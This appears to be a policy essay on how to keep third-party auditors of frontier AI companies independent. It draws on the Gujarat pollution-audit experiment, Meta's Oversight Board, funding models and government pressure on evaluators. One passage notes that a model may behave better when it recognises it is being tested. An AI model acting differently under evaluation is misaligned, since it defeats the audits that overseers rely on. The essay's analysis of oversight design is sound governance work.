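Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. It creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

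The accord came with no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could keep all of these promises without anyone completing an audit.

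A bigger gap is that the accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. The accord does not rule this out or stop a company from limiting the audit to controls it knows work well. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards.

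| | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | The company |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | The company that hires the auditor |
| What access does it get? | Much like an employee's | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | A committee of the company's board |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

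An evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems still needs employees to explain where the problems are. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what employees can safely say. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

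OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

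Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it something he should not have, and a company may enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders cannot tell whether either happened here without the messages or the investigation's report.

The dismissals affect METR regardless of who is right. An OpenAI employee who read about them has a new reason to check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and evaluators rely on informal answers to learn which documents to ask for. Companies could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting evaluators see any disciplinary case that involves contact with them.

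The law offers these employees little help. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI governance well beyond the state, so adding approved evaluators to the list could have a wide effect.

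### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from an experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine the factory, cut off its electricity and water, or close it. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

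The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and picked about half of them at random. The other factories went on hiring auditors as before. For the chosen ones, the experiment changed several things at once for two years:

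- The economists assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- A separate technical team repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, without warning them which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them rather than measuring badly.

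Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when their pay came from the pool, but kept misreporting for factories that paid them directly. So the problem was the auditors' incentives, not their competence.

The factories also cut their emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was a modest reduction, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

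The economists made all the changes at once, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied the random assignment but let companies keep paying their auditors might get much less honesty. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Copying the experiment for AI

Under the accord, as in the old system in Gujarat, each company picks and pays its own auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and other companies will notice. That does not mean AI auditors are inventing results, and METR, which takes no fees from the companies, has less reason than the Gujarat auditors to please them. But paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would cost so little that it would be unwise to wait for a scandal before changing the incentives.

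The comparison breaks down in several places, starting with the small number of AI companies. If someone repeats a fifth of an auditor's work at random, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false reports is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

An auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of being caught, and that chance rises to 89% for one who falsifies ten. A frontier AI evaluator might write only one or two major reports a year, so a second team would need to re-check all of them.

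That second team would be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI does not meaningfully exist yet. If only three organisations could do the work, a company would still have a one-in-three chance of drawing the most lenient, and the same few people would keep meeting one another. Methods are a problem as well. AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

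Pollution is also easier to check than a model's behavior, because anyone with the right equipment can sample a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for how likely a model may be to deceive its users, and two honest evaluators could interpret the same evidence differently, as METR found at Anthropic. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with the second team, they might learn to give the conventional answer.

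Re-checking is also riskier when a model is unreleased, because each extra team with access increases the chance of a leak. But an AI test is easier to repeat than a smoke inspection. A company can save an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, so a second team can run the same tests on it, whereas the smoke is gone by the time a second inspector arrives. A model may still behave better when it recognises a test, much as a factory might burn cleaner fuel on inspection day.

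The most important difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could respond to an honest report by shutting a factory down, which is why factories cleaned up. Under the accord, the report goes to the company's own board. Honest reports would have some value in informing the directors, but the directors could still release a dangerous model.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also give an outside body some power over its own decisions. Meta did this in 2020 with its Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Just Security, September 2026), Suzanne Nossel, who has served on the board, draws lessons for AI from the board's record. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

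Some of the safeguards for the independence of Meta's Oversight Board have held. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and could not take the money back, and the trustees may not remove board members because of how they decide a case. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. The board has overruled Meta many times, including in four of its first five decisions.

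The board has much less power over broader policy, where Meta has to respond to its recommendations but does not have to follow them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its normal procedure. If an AI company copied this arrangement, its evaluator might be able to block one feature of a product but have no say over whether the company trains its next model.

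The board also depends on Meta for information. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year, newspapers revealed how widely Meta exempted prominent users from its ordinary rules, and the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about this. METR's access inside Anthropic is better in this respect, because evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves rely less on its answers.

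The board also did not protect Meta from the government. An outside body can endorse a company's decision without making the company more willing to defend it under political pressure. The board had upheld Trump's suspension, though it objected that Meta set no time limit. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. Meta may have had ordinary legal reasons to settle, but a court had dismissed Trump's similar lawsuit against Twitter in 2022, and many people saw the payment as an attempt to win the president's favour.

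### Should the government do the testing?

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether frontier AI needs private auditors. Governments usually turn to them when there are too many inspections for officials to handle. American agencies, for example, rely on approved private assessors to check the security of the many cloud services they use. There are about five leading AI companies, so officials could do the inspections themselves. The institute thinks this might be quicker than setting up a new profession of private auditors. Companies would also not pay their own examiners, and the testing would stay close to the classified information that some of it requires.

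This is a strong argument about independence from companies. But the institute also points out that a government evaluator would have to hire people from the leading AI companies, because few others have the skills, and many would later go back. It would therefore need rules that keep staff away from their former employers' models and make them wait before returning to industry. Judging by a draft bill in the House of Representatives, it would also need about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI receives.

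The argument is much weaker when applied to independence from the state. Even if no company pays a government evaluator, the president may still be able to dismiss its director and the White House may still be able to withhold its reports, as is the case with CAISSI.

The institute accepts that a mixture of government and private testing would be reasonable if the number of assessments grew. A better reason for having both is that they have different weaknesses. CAISI is more vulnerable to pressure from the White House, while METR is more vulnerable to losing access to models. If both tested the same model and only one found it safe, Congress and the public would know what to investigate. This would work like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, as long as neither evaluator saw the other's results before finishing.

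### How a state could press a private evaluator

Private evaluators have much stronger free speech protection than government ones. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A CAISI scientist whose report embarrasses the president therefore has little constitutional protection. If METR published the same report and the government punished it, METR could sue, as Anthropic did after its dispute with the Pentagon.

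The government could still put pressure on it in several ways.

Under Amodei's November principles, the government would license the outside organisations that test models. Officials could then refuse to renew the licence of an evaluator they disliked. A law could make this harder by listing the grounds for refusal and letting the evaluator keep working until a court ruled.

Evaluators need security clearances to test for some of the worst dangers, such as a model helping someone build nuclear weapons, and courts rarely question a decision to withdraw one. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had said that the 2020 election was secure. He also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the private cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. An AI evaluator might face similar treatment after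 an unwelcome finding.

METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. It is funded by donations, so losing this work would not ruin it. A consultancy like Accenture, which earns a great deal from government contracts, has far more to lose.

The June export control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models but did not require any company to dismiss its evaluators. If the models had stayed online for Americans, however, the order would have prevented evaluators abroad and foreign staff at American evaluators from testing them. An evaluator that moved to another country would therefore be free of American licensing, but the US government could more easily cut off its access to the models.

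**Gag orders.** The FBI can demand customer records from communications companies and forbid them to disclose the demand. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, received such a demand in 2004. He could not publicly say he had received it until 2010, and a court did not fully lift the gag order until 2015. These powers are unlikely to apply to an evaluator, but they could apply to an AI company that it inspects. The company would then have to hide part of its work from the evaluator, and METR's right to disclose redactions would be useless if the company could not admit that it was withholding something.

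Officials may find it easiest to put pressure on an evaluator through the companies, by suggesting that they choose a different one. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing an organisation for its views. That ruling would help an evaluator that could prove coercion, but a private conversation leaves little evidence. The accord gives officials regular opportunities for such conversations. The director of national intelligence chairs the government task force that agreed the audit deadlines with the companies. One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic.

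Private organisations respond to such pressure in very different ways. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large law firms that had worked for his opponents or employed them, suspending clearances and restricting access to federal buildings. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals with the administration and promised almost $1 billion of free legal work for causes it supported. Most of the firms that faced the choice gave in, even though they were rich and had many litigators. A small non-profit might be more willing to resist because it has fewer clients to lose, but it would struggle to pay for the lawsuit.

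Having several evaluators in different countries would make it harder for a government to suppress a finding, because it would have to silence all of them and some would be outside its reach. Those evaluators would need to have tested the model before the government cut off their access.

### Who should pay

Donations fund METR, so it does not depend on company fees or government budgets. But donors can lose interest, and they may have their own views about how dangerous AI is. An evaluator whose donors fear AI might find it hard to report that a model is safe.

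The main alternatives are a levy on AI companies, an endowment, and contributions from several governments. For an evaluator that costs $30 million a year, the sources of money compare as follows:

| Source | What it would take | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors who keep giving | Each donor |
| Levy | 0.03% of revenue, if the companies together earn $100 billion | Whoever sets the levy |
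| Endowment | $750 million, if the evaluator spends 4% a year | Nobody, short of seizing it |
| Six governments | $5 million each | Each government, for its own share |

A levy comes closest to the common pool in Gujarat, because a company pays the same whatever the evaluator finds. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. An AI version without compulsory membership would be much weaker, since a company could leave after a bad report and stop paying fees.

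A levy does not protect an evaluator from the state, though. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board gets most of its money from a levy on those companies and none from the government, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and a later chair resigned at the SEC's request in 2025.

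A large enough endowment gives an evaluator the most freedom. The $130 million that Meta first gave its Oversight Board would produce only about $5 million a year at a 4% return, far less than the board cost to run, so the board's trust had to spend its capital. Meta added $150 million in 2022. A body that will need more money from the same company in a few years is independent only until then. But if an endowment covers all of an evaluator's costs, nobody can cut off its funding when it becomes lazy or incompetent.

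Funding from several governments would protect an evaluator against any one of them, as long as none provided too large a share. If one of six equal contributors withdrew, the evaluator would lose 17% of its income, which a reserve could cover for years. But the funders should have no power to dismiss the evaluator's head, or one of them could organise a vote like the one that removed José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

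A reasonable plan would be to start with an endowment that covers a few years' work and add a levy, with the rate fixed in law and an independent administrator collecting and distributing the money. Only a law, not funding, can give the evaluator a right to enter a company.
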